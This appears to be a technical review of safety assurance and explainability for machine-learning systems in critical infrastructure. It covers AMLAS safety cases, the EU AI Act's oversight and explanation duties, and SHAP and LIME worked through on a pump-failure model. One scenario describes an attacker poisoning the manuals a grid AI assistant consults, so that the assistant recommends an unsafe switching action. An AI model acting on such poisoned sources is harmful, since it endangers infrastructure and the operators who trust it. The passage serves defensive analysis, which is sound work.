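The first stage is scoping. The plant's engineers supply the system's safety requirements, along with descriptions of the pump, its surroundings and the model's role. They then decide what the model must achieve. They can set less demanding requirements where a component without machine learning provides independent protection, as the electrical trip does. They also have to consider the control-room staff, who might catch a bad output or come to trust the model too much. This stage produces written safety requirements for the model and an argument that explains its scope. The argument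 assumes that the plant's own safety process identified the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole plant has to justify that assumption.

The stop-sign example shows how much judgement this takes. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from how many signs a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles, and they end up requiring the detector to find a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. Missing a sign in a few frames is acceptable because the car gets many frames of each sign. But if a branch hides the sign, for example, the detector may miss it in frame after frame, as the tracking program did with pedestrians. The pump model has the same weakness if it scores a reading every minute and one faulty sensor distorts every reading.

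In the second stage, the developers translate the plant's requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the model. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. A performance requirement for the pump might be that in 99 of 100 bearing failures, the model's score rises above the alarm threshold at least 24 hours ahead and stays there for ten minutes. The robustness requirement might be that this holds at every pump load, in summer and winter, and with the noise expected from an ageing sensor. Domain experts then review whether a model that met these requirements would give the control room its warning. Engineers can also check this by simulating a plant with such a model. The evidence from this stage is the requirements and the validation results.

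The third stage deals with data. The developers set requirements for four properties:

- Relevance: the records come from pumps and sensors like the plant's.
- Accuracy: the labels are right, so a pump that staff stopped in time doesn't count as healthy.
- Balance: there are enough failures among the many hours of normal running.
- Completeness: the records cover the loads, seasons and sensor conditions in the robustness requirement.

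The available data often don't meet the requirements. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany although the car was for British roads, so the developers had to remove irrelevant signs. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. A pump supplier short of failure records might also add synthetic data, but would then have to argue that a simulated failing bearing vibrates like a real one. The evidence from this stage includes a report justifying the data requirements, a log of how the developers obtained the data, and the results of checks on the data. The developers also divide the data into a development set, an internal test set, and a verification set that the development team doesn't control.

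The fourth stage is learning. The team records each decision about the type of model and the training method, and the reasons for it, in a development log. It usually trains many candidates, tests them on the internal test set and chooses among those that meet the requirements. For the pump, the team would balance missed failures against false alarms when choosing. The log, the test results and the chosen model are the evidence.

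A system for treating sepsis shows how a hazard can affect a model's training. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Habli and colleagues report that a model trained to recommend doses proposed a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Guided by AMLAS, the researchers added a penalty for large changes, altered the model's inputs and retrained it. The figure fell to 8%, which was still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone would have to argue that it was acceptable.

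In the fifth stage, verification, people independent of the developers test the model on the data kept back for this purpose. They choose difficult but realistic cases, such as a sign half hidden in fog. They may also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a property holds, for instance that small changes to an input can't change the output. Paterson and colleagues say these proofs don't yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. The evidence from this stage is the verification results and a justification of the test data.

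Difficult cases help find weaknesses, but estimating a failure rate requires a random sample, so the pump supplier needs two sets of tests.

The sixth stage is deployment. The developers list their assumptions about the hardware, software and sensors in the plant, check them, and test the model again once it is installed. For example, the pump network may have to run on a small processor beside the pump, which could require a compressed version that gives slightly different scores. The team also needs a way to monitor the model in service and a plan for what to do if it stops meeting its requirements. This stage produces the list of assumptions, a report on the checks, and the plan and results for the installation tests.

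People also have to watch for changes that call the original requirements into question. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged while a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map it gave the clinician. The team had to return to the hazard analysis that provides input to the first stage.

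### What a completed AMLAS case is worth

A completed case supports the claim that the model meets the safety requirements given to it, in the environment described. AMLAS doesn't determine how safe the model must be. That has to come from elsewhere, such as an existing system, a standard or the judgement of experts and users. When Hawkins and colleagues applied the full method to a satellite that detects wildfires, they required the alert system to find 95% of the active fires in its images. They limited false alerts to 52 a month, the average for an existing service.

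The evidence that AMLAS works is still limited. Researchers have used it in health care, aerospace and the car industry, but Paterson and colleagues describe their own stop-sign case as illustrative and say they are still evaluating the method. They regard an independent study by Borg and colleagues, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), as especially useful. It presents a safety case for an automatic pedestrian-braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the AMLAS process produces. A plant might reasonably ask for less evidence for a pump with its own electrical trip. AMLAS is designed mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. Its developers say it needs more work before it suits other kinds of machine learning, and they did not design it for large language models.

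### What the BIG argument adds

An AMLAS case leaves out much of what determines whether people get hurt. Habli and colleagues, whose group also developed AMLAS, put such a case inside a larger structure called the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument.

An argument about the whole system sits directly above the model. It has to show that the system stays safe inside and outside its intended operating conditions, and it covers backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. For the pump, engineers would argue here that the trip works when the model fails. They would also have to show that staff can act on a warning, which means studying how people really work. In intensive care, for example, the written procedure may require a prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may ask for the drug first and write the prescription later. Software that required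 the prescription first could delay treatment.

The top-level argument is ethical. It covers who benefits from the system, who bears the remaining risk, and whether the people affected would accept the trade-off. If the pump model let the plant cut its inspections, the company would save money while the maintenance crew took on more risk. AMLAS has no place to record this shift in risk. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, so this part of a case is likely to depend heavily on judgement.

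The last addition is an argument for general-purpose models, such as large language models, whose developers don't know where customers will use them. This argument has to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or that safeguards control that capability. A pump supplier might build its product on such a model, and the plant would then need this argument as well as evidence about bearings. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and hasn't yet had independent scrutiny. They also call for case studies of real AI systems, which the BIG argument needs as much as any other method.

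### Keeping a case valid when the model changes

Traditional safety cases suit equipment that stays the same between reviews, but AI suppliers may retrain a model every month. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when it changes. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviews 112 studies of AI safety cases and related methods and provides reusable templates.

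The templates sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. A claim can be absolute ("the system is acceptably safe"), marginal ("it is at least as safe as the previous version"), limited to stated conditions, or based on something the system can't do. For instance, the plant can use evidence about its network to support the claim that the pump model can't send commands to equipment, regardless of what happens inside the model.

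For a changing model, the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support it:

- a formal procedure controlled the change, and the plant can return to the old version
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests
- measurements in service stay within limits set beforehand
- records show that someone reviewed the safety case and approved it again

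The comparison between versions is the weakest part. Suppose the old pump model missed 3 of 300 recorded failures and the new one misses 7. The update would pass because the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the observed miss rate has more than doubled. Smaller tests are easier to pass, and several updates in a row could each make the model a little worse without anyone detecting it. Another of Lee and colleagues' templates has a better test, which requires the developer to show with stated confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a fixed margin. Using less data then makes the test harder to pass. To prevent gradual decline, the plant should compare every version with the original requirement as well as with its predecessor.

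Even with a good template, people must notice each change and find the evidence it affects. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating this with the Composable Assurance Framework. Its basic unit is a machine-readable record of one safety property, which contains the property's name and description, how it was measured, the result, the conditions under which it holds, and a link to the evidence. The record also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model or data file. If the supplier retrains the pump network, the file's hash changes, so software can detect that the old test results belong to a different model.

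The software then uses rules to calculate how changing or combining components affects a property. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from a collection of 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate. The developers add 2,000 documents rated 80% accurate, and the software calculates a new rating of 92%, the average weighted by the number of documents. Other rules make one property depend on another. For example, a performance score counts only if a check shows that training finished properly. Before release, the software compares the records with a safety policy and blocks any version that fails. To save time, it rechecks only the parts that a change affects.

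The calculations are reliable only if the rules are. If most users ask about subjects in the new documents, the chatbot's answers could be much less accurate than 92%. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote, a cautious developer might give the pair the lower of their two robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would become 0.6. But even the lower score can be too high. If one model catches 80% of pump failures, another catches 60%, and the alarm sounds only when both agree, the pair could catch as few as 40% if they miss different failures.

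The framework also applies after release. In the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the software automatically restores the previous version. But the rate probably rose because users had begun asking about subjects the documents didn't cover well, so the older version might do no better. An automatic rule can detect that a claim is no longer true without being able to fix the cause.

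Zhao describes the chatbot as a proof of concept and accepts that the method works best for measurable properties. For matters of judgement, he suggests that an expert should sign a review before the software allows a release. The framework's main contribution may be that it can immediately show a plant which evidence is out of date, which people often neglect to check when they work from a long document.

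### Can one framework serve every sector?

Synoptix, a consultancy, argues that standard lists of controls can't cover the particular risks of each model, dataset and use. Organisations also struggle to turn principles such as fairness and transparency into technical work. They divide the work between existing teams, so nobody may be responsible for a risk that involves more than one team. For example, an attacker could make a model biased by tampering with its training data, and the security and ethics teams might each think the other should deal with it. Synoptix favours assurance cases like those used in aerospace and defence. It has a commercial interest in the subject, but its criticism is consistent with experience elsewhere. Researchers who applied AMLAS to a system for treating sepsis found it very difficult to define the scope and requirements, because sepsis and the hospital setting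 are so complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work closely together to define unsafe treatment.

Supporters of general methods reply that the structure of an argument can transfer between sectors even though its content can't. AMLAS leaves blanks for the content and relies on other standards for the wider system, such as ISO 21448 for cars. England's National Health Service has supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in health care. This division of labour seems right, but Paterson and colleagues warn that people can reuse an argument where it doesn't apply. For example, a supplier might copy its case for a water company's pumps into a bid for a power station and change only the names.

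*Mind the Gap*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), raises a more basic problem. Methods for auditing AI and criteria for accrediting the auditors are both still developing. Some assurance methods already suit narrow applications, which would include the pump model, but those for large language models are at an early stage. Standards bodies have begun to respond. In 2025, for example, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

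### Confidence in the argument

People can be too confident in a safety case even when its evidence is good. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the three subclaims in the pump's assurance case. If the top claim depends on all three, the assessor can be only about 85% sure of it, because the three 5% doubts could add up. A real case may have dozens of subclaims, yet few frameworks require anyone to calculate the resulting confidence in the top claim.

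This doubt about the argument is often called assurance uncertainty. It differs from the model's uncertainty about whether a particular bearing is failing. The safety researcher Simon Burton and his colleagues have studied assurance uncertainty. Paterson and colleagues credit them with an argument structure for machine learning that addresses how uncertainty affects confidence in the case, but object that it gives developers no guidance on connecting the argument to their daily work.

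York's answer is to attach a separate "confidence argument" to any important step. For example, engineers might explain why they believe they have found all the hazards. But these arguments are in words and don't produce a number. Paterson and colleagues also leave them out of AMLAS's scoping pattern to keep it readable, although they say a developer may need them there.

Others have tried to calculate confidence. Lee and colleagues point to work using subjective logic, which gives each claim degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty and combines them through the argument. The inputs are hard to estimate because experts seldom learn how often such judgements turn out to be right. Rough figures can still be useful if the assessor doesn't take the total too seriously. If the engineers are 99% sure of the pump model's test results but only 70% sure that the training records resemble their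 own pump, another thousand tests on the same records would be a waste of effort.

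## What are explanations expected to do in critical infrastructure?

People want explanations of AI for several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. Suppose the pump model raises an alarm, with a report that rising vibration contributed most. Whether that report is good enough depends on who is reading it and what they have to decide.

### Who uses explanations

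The supplier's developers want to find faults in the model. If most of the failure records came from plants with one brand of data logger, the network may have learned to recognise the logger instead of the failing bearing. To discover this, the developers need a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would send them looking for the wrong fault. They can wait hours for an answer and cope with technical detail. The explanation needn't cover every case, since finding even one real fault is useful.

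An assessor has to judge a claim about how the model will behave throughout its service life. To support that judgment, explanations must be faithful to the model and cover all the cases in its operational design domain. Past alarms are a poor sample of those cases because when the model misses a fault, such as a failing bearing, there is no alarm to explain.

Control-room staff have to decide whether to act on a system's warning. They need an explanation quickly, and it has to help them tell good warnings from bad ones. An explanation that sounds equally convincing for both is of no use to them.

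An accident investigator has plenty of time but needs a record that includes the sensor readings, the version of the model and the alarm settings, so that someone can run the model again and get the same result. If the supplier has since retrained the model and deleted the old version, nobody may ever learn why it gave no warning. The investigator also needs to know what explanation the staff saw at the time, even if it was wrong, because it may have influenced what they did.

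People affected by a decision, such as a household whose electricity a utility has cut off, need an explanation in plain language with enough detail for them to object. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that consumers can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing why a company made it.

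Some of these needs conflict. A short account in plain language leaves out most of what a network computed, so it lacks details a developer needs. An operator with two minutes can't read the detailed explanation an assessor would want to study for a week.

### Which infrastructure systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the supplier of a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as the plant in the pump example, is the "deployer".

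Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, as the Austrian communications regulator RTR explains. An AI system in a power station therefore falls under this point only if it is used as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a narrow gateway.

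The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, changed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The preamble excludes systems intended only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance. The provider determines the intended purpose, so how it describes its own product can affect whether the law treats that product as high-risk.

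The pump model is probably not high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's set of draft examples, excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines from the high-risk category because the existing safety systems work independently of it. It also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because the warning is one precaution among several and the system takes no action itself. The high-risk examples include an AI pressure sensor in a water network, a system that adjusts traffic lights, and even a translation tool that a transport control centre uses to talk to drivers.

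Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only adds to the information available. The same product could easily fit both descriptions.

The argument for excluding outage warnings is also incomplete, because the Commission points out that a mistaken warning doesn't cause an outage but doesn't discuss missed warnings. This omission matters little while the other precautions remain in place. But if the power plant cut its pump inspections because it trusted the model, a missed warning could endanger people, and the model might then meet the second part of the new definition.

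None of these examples is final. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. The definition changed two months later. The guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

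AI can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. This is how medical devices come under the Act's requirements. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft or, since July 2026, to machinery. Lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the rules for those products instead.

### What deployers and overseers must be able to understand

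Article 13 deals with information for deployers. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it
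- foreseeable situations in which it could endanger people
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its outputs
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the outputs
- the arrangements for human oversight
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

What Article 13 requires depends on the meaning of "interpret". On a narrow reading, the plant's staff must understand what a score of 0.8 means, how often such scores turn out to be right, and when to distrust them. On a broader reading, they must also be able to find out why this pump scored 0.8 tonight. The general duty in the article's first paragraph allows the broader reading. But the instructions must describe an ability to explain outputs only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems may lawfully lack one. The narrow reading therefore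 fits the text better. On that reading, a provider could comply by describing the system's performance and limits well, and nothing in Article 13 expressly requires an explanation to be faithful.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with the people who oversee an AI system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes its aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Human oversight therefore has to address the risks that testing, data checks and risk management have not removed.

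Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it in a safe state. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

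The EU AI Act's human oversight requirements (Article 14) are more demanding in practice than its transparency requirements (Article 13), because people can't sensibly override a system without some way of knowing when it is wrong. An explanation is one way, but a second sensor or an independent calculation could also work, and Article 14 doesn't specify which the provider must offer. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what an overseer might take into account. It also doesn't specify how quickly staff must be able to detect an error, though the ability to override a recommendation is of little use if they discover the error after the deadline for acting.

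Stopping a system safely can also be difficult. Staff can switch off the pump model and go back to regular inspections, but if they switch off a system that is balancing a grid, someone has to be ready to take over at once.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

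The European Commission's *Article 86* expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed under point 2 of Annex III. The law firm Steptoe reads the article the same way in *EU AI Act Decoded*. If a network operator cuts off a district on the advice of a high-risk grid model, the residents have no right under Article 86 to learn what the model contributed. The article also excludes products such as medical devices, unless their use is listed separately in Annex III.

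The exclusion is easy to defend for most grid and water systems, because their decisions concern equipment and whole areas, and explaining them publicly could help an attacker. It is harder to defend when an operator has to choose whom to disconnect. The people who lose power may suffer as much as someone refused a loan, and they have less chance of finding out why they were chosen.

Other laws may fill part of this gap. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes precedence where it provides one. The GDPR provisions cover significant decisions about an individual that a computer makes on its own using personal data. A household disconnected automatically because of its smart-meter readings might be able to use them, but they would not help a district that lost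 power because an engineer accepted a model's advice about a substation.

The exclusion applies to the system, not the company. If a water supplier used AI to judge its customers' creditworthiness, that system would come under a different entry in Annex III, and the customers could still ask for an explanation.

### Dates and missing standards

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what anyone can claim under Article 86 until then.

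Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment doesn't settle whether new weights count as a significant change of design, which will matter a great deal for AI that suppliers retrain every month.

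The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one of their reasons for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Until such a standard covers transparency and oversight, suppliers and inspectors have no agreed way to measure whether a system is "sufficiently transparent", and suppliers could meet the duty with explanations that nobody has shown to be correct or useful. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying the requirements, including Articles 13 and 14.

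### What sector regulators want

EASA has gone furthest in separating the audiences. Its March 2024 guidance treats explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. One set of objectives serves engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need to understand the system during development or after an incident. The other, which EASA calls operational explainability, serves pilots and air traffic controllers. For them, the developer has to decide what to explain, in how much detail and when, given the urgency of the situation. The developer must also make sure that the explanations are valid, which comes much closer to requiring faithfulness than the AI Act does.

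The AI Act's rules and aviation rules are likely to converge. Under the July amendment, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 can therefore apply to cockpit systems through aviation law.

Nuclear regulators have been less specific. In September 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but sets no test for explanations. The regulators give weight to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, so an advisory tool with a reliable backup needs less scrutiny than a controller without one. The UK regulator's 2021 study was more demanding because it tied confidence in a system to being able to predict its behaviour.

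In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, led by those of the United States and Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies want operators to understand the AI they install, keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and have a way to carry on safely when the AI fails. They treat explanation as one of several aids to supervision. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a CSIRO review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, counts this guidance among the frameworks that offer useful principles but little help with old equipment, continuous operation, vendor-controlled models, or urgent decisions.

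### The constraints of a working control room

Thapa and colleagues examined 226 sources and compared the conditions that researchers assume with those that operators face. Researchers usually test a safeguard offline, with good data and full access to the model, while operators have to keep the service running, often with equipment decades older than the AI. The review concerns large general-purpose models, but most of these conditions would apply equally to the pump network. Much of the evidence about these conditions comes from practitioners, standards and policy documents, so the review identifies the problems but doesn't measure how common they are.

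When operators have little time to intervene, they can't read much. Suppose a grid operator has ten minutes before a transformer overheats. If confirming the alert takes three minutes, getting approval takes four and switching the load takes two, one minute remains for the explanation. An explanation that took five minutes to understand would make the outcome worse, however accurate it was.

Partial observability means that operators can't measure everything that matters. If dirty lubricant is damaging a pump's bearing and no sensor monitors the lubricant, even the most faithful explanation possible can include only temperature and vibration. The maintenance crew would get a correct description of the model's reasoning but would not learn from it what is wrong with the pump.

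A plant that uses a closed vendor model can't inspect the network, and if the vendor also supplies the explanations, the plant has few ways to check them. An update could suddenly change both the warnings and the explanations.

Operators also have little tolerance for false alarms, and explanations don't necessarily reduce the work of handling them. If the plant extended the model to 200 pumps and each produced one false alarm a month, staff would face nearly seven a day. Spending ten minutes on each explanation would take more than an hour a day, and many people would stop reading them after a few weeks.

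From constraints like these, Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard will be useful in practice:

- Detection-to-containment latency is the time from the start of a problem until someone has confirmed that it is under control, including the time people need to interpret the alert.
- Explainability and interpretability mean helping operators decide whether to trust a recommendation, escalate it, override it or fall back on something else.
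- Adversarial robustness is safety against attackers who adapt and combine several methods.
- Supply-chain risk mitigation means knowing where models and data came from, controlling updates and being able to undo them quickly.
- Incident response means being able to isolate a faulty AI system, preserve the evidence and keep the service going.

Under the second criterion, an explanation should connect the output to its uncertainty, the origin of its information, any limits it breaks and the fallback actions available. Much of this information concerns the surrounding system, so engineers could provide it without knowing how the network reached its answer. The criterion is therefore easier to meet than a demand for faithfulness, but it is also less useful to an assessor, who can't infer from a well-designed alarm screen that the model will behave safely in untested conditions.

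One of the review's scenarios shows why the origin of information matters. A grid company uses an AI assistant that consults engineering manuals and past incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. If the assistant had explained that it was following the manual, the explanation could have been faithful, but it would have made the operator more confident. The operator needed a warning that someone had changed the manual.

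Thapa and colleagues don't present their criteria as a complete compliance framework, and they set no threshold for meeting any of them. An operator would still have to decide how many seconds an explanation may take for a particular alarm. The table lists these criteria alongside legal and regulatory requirements.

| Demand | Source | Property the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Help developers find and correct faults | EASA's guidance on development | Faithfulness |
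| Let an assessor predict behaviour in service | UK nuclear regulator's 2021 study | Faithfulness, and coverage of all cases in the operational design domain |
| Let the deployer interpret outputs and use them properly | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Clarity about what an output means and when to distrust it |
| Let overseers notice errors, override the system and stop it | EU AI Act, Article 14 | A visible difference between good and bad outputs, in time to act |
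| Give pilots and controllers valid explanations when they need them | EASA's guidance on operations | Validity, suitable detail and timing |
| Support a decision under pressure | Thapa and colleagues | Speed, with uncertainty, origin of information and fallback actions |
| Let an investigator reconstruct what happened | EASA's guidance; logs under Article 13 | A reproducible record of inputs, model version and outputs |
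| Let an affected person understand and challenge a decision | EU AI Act, Article 86, which excludes infrastructure safety components; in some cases the GDPR | Plain language, with enough detail to object |

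## How do current explainability methods work?

Most research on explaining complex models concerns feature importance, according to *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021). A feature is an input to the model, such as a temperature reading, and feature-importance methods aim to score each input for its part in an output. Most of these methods are local, meaning they explain one output at a time. To learn about the model as a whole, someone has to collect many such explanations and look for patterns.

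A single alarm from the pump model is enough to compare the main methods. Suppose the bearing usually runs at 70°C and vibrates at 2 mm per second. Tonight it is at 90°C and 7 mm per second, and the network puts the risk of failure at 0.80. The alarm sounds whenever the predicted risk reaches 0.50. An engineer can also run the network on other combinations of these readings:

| Temperature | Vibration | Predicted risk |
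|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.10 |
| High | Usual | 0.30 |
| Usual | High | 0.20 |
| High | High | 0.80 |

The predicted risk is 0.70 higher with tonight's readings than with the usual ones. Both readings contributed, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the rise between them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Raising the temperature adds 0.20 to the risk if vibration is at its usual level, and 0.60 if vibration is already high. Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who help one another. He averaged what each player added on joining the game, across every order in which the players could join.

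To apply this to a model, treat its $d$ inputs as the players and its output as the winnings. The share of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all the inputs and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the predicted risk when the inputs in $S$ have tonight's values and the others have their usual ones. The bracket is therefore what input $i$ adds to the group, and the fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. With two inputs, each fraction is one half:

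$$\phi_{\text{temperature}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.20) = 0.40$$

$$\phi_{\text{vibration}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.30) = 0.30$$

The two attributions add up to the rise of 0.70.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on Shapley values. Using earlier results from game theory, they showed that Shapley values are the only way to give each input a single number while meeting three conditions. The numbers plus a fixed starting value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its number must not fall. This is a good argument for Shapley values if the engineer needs one number per input.

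For the pump, it probably isn't. High temperature alone adds 0.20 and high vibration alone adds 0.10. The other 0.40 appears only when both are high, and the formula splits it equally between them. So the two attributions don't show the interaction, which causes more than half of the rise. A second network could predict 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.80 for the same four combinations and have the same attributions, 0.40 and 0.30, with no interaction. An engineer who saw only the attributions couldn't tell the two networks apart, even though the second would sound the alarm for a hot bearing that was vibrating normally.

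*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes an extension called the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives groups of inputs their own shares. It would assign 0.20 to temperature, 0.10 to vibration and 0.40 to the pair. The drawback is that the list of shares can get long, since a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs.

The attributions also depend on the baseline, the set of values that counts as usual. If this pump stood in a hot room where its bearing always ran at 90°C, the attributions would be zero for temperature and 0.50 for vibration, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. If half of the reference records came from hot rooms and half from cool ones, the attributions would be 0.20 for temperature and 0.40 for vibration, which reverses their original order even though the network and tonight's readings are the same. Sarpong and Commey show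 the same effect with a simple product of two inputs and note that each answer is correct for its own baseline. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attributions also publishes the assumptions behind them.

When inputs tend to rise and fall together, as temperature and vibration do in a failing bearing, the analyst must also choose how to fill in the left-out inputs. The interventional version of the calculation draws them from reference records, regardless of the other readings. This can mean running the network on a very hot bearing that barely vibrates, a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. The conditional version averages only over records that match the known readings, so the combinations stay realistic, but it can give credit to an input that the network ignores. If temperature and vibration always rose together and the network used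 only temperature, vibration would still get half the credit.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then made it practical to compute by assuming that the inputs are independent, which leads to the interventional calculation. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers still disagree about which version is better. The interventional version is probably better for a developer looking for faults in the pump network, because it assigns no importance to inputs the network ignores.

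Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible group of inputs. A model with $d$ inputs has $2^d$ groups, which is over a million for 20 inputs, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP samples some of the groups and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression. It requires only the ability to run the model. For models made of many decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

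### Local surrogate models: LIME

A curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on complex models being similar. It fits a simple model to the outputs of the complex one near a single input:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that people can recognise, such as the words in a document or patches of an image. For the pump, these might be "high temperature" and "high vibration".
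2. Make many altered copies by switching off a random selection of the parts.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original input.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results. It is usually a linear model with only a few terms, whose coefficients serve as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

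$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of parts still switched on in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near the input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

LIME's result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which someone has to choose. If the four combinations in the pump table have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.40 for temperature and 0.30 for vibration, the same as the Shapley values. If the weights fall very steeply, the coefficients approach 0.60 and 0.50, which are the amounts the predicted risk would drop if that reading alone went back to its usual level. These add up to 1.10, so they can't be read as shares of the 0.70 rise. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen their weights by rule of thumb,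 but Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME reproduce Shapley values for any number of inputs, provided there is no complexity penalty.

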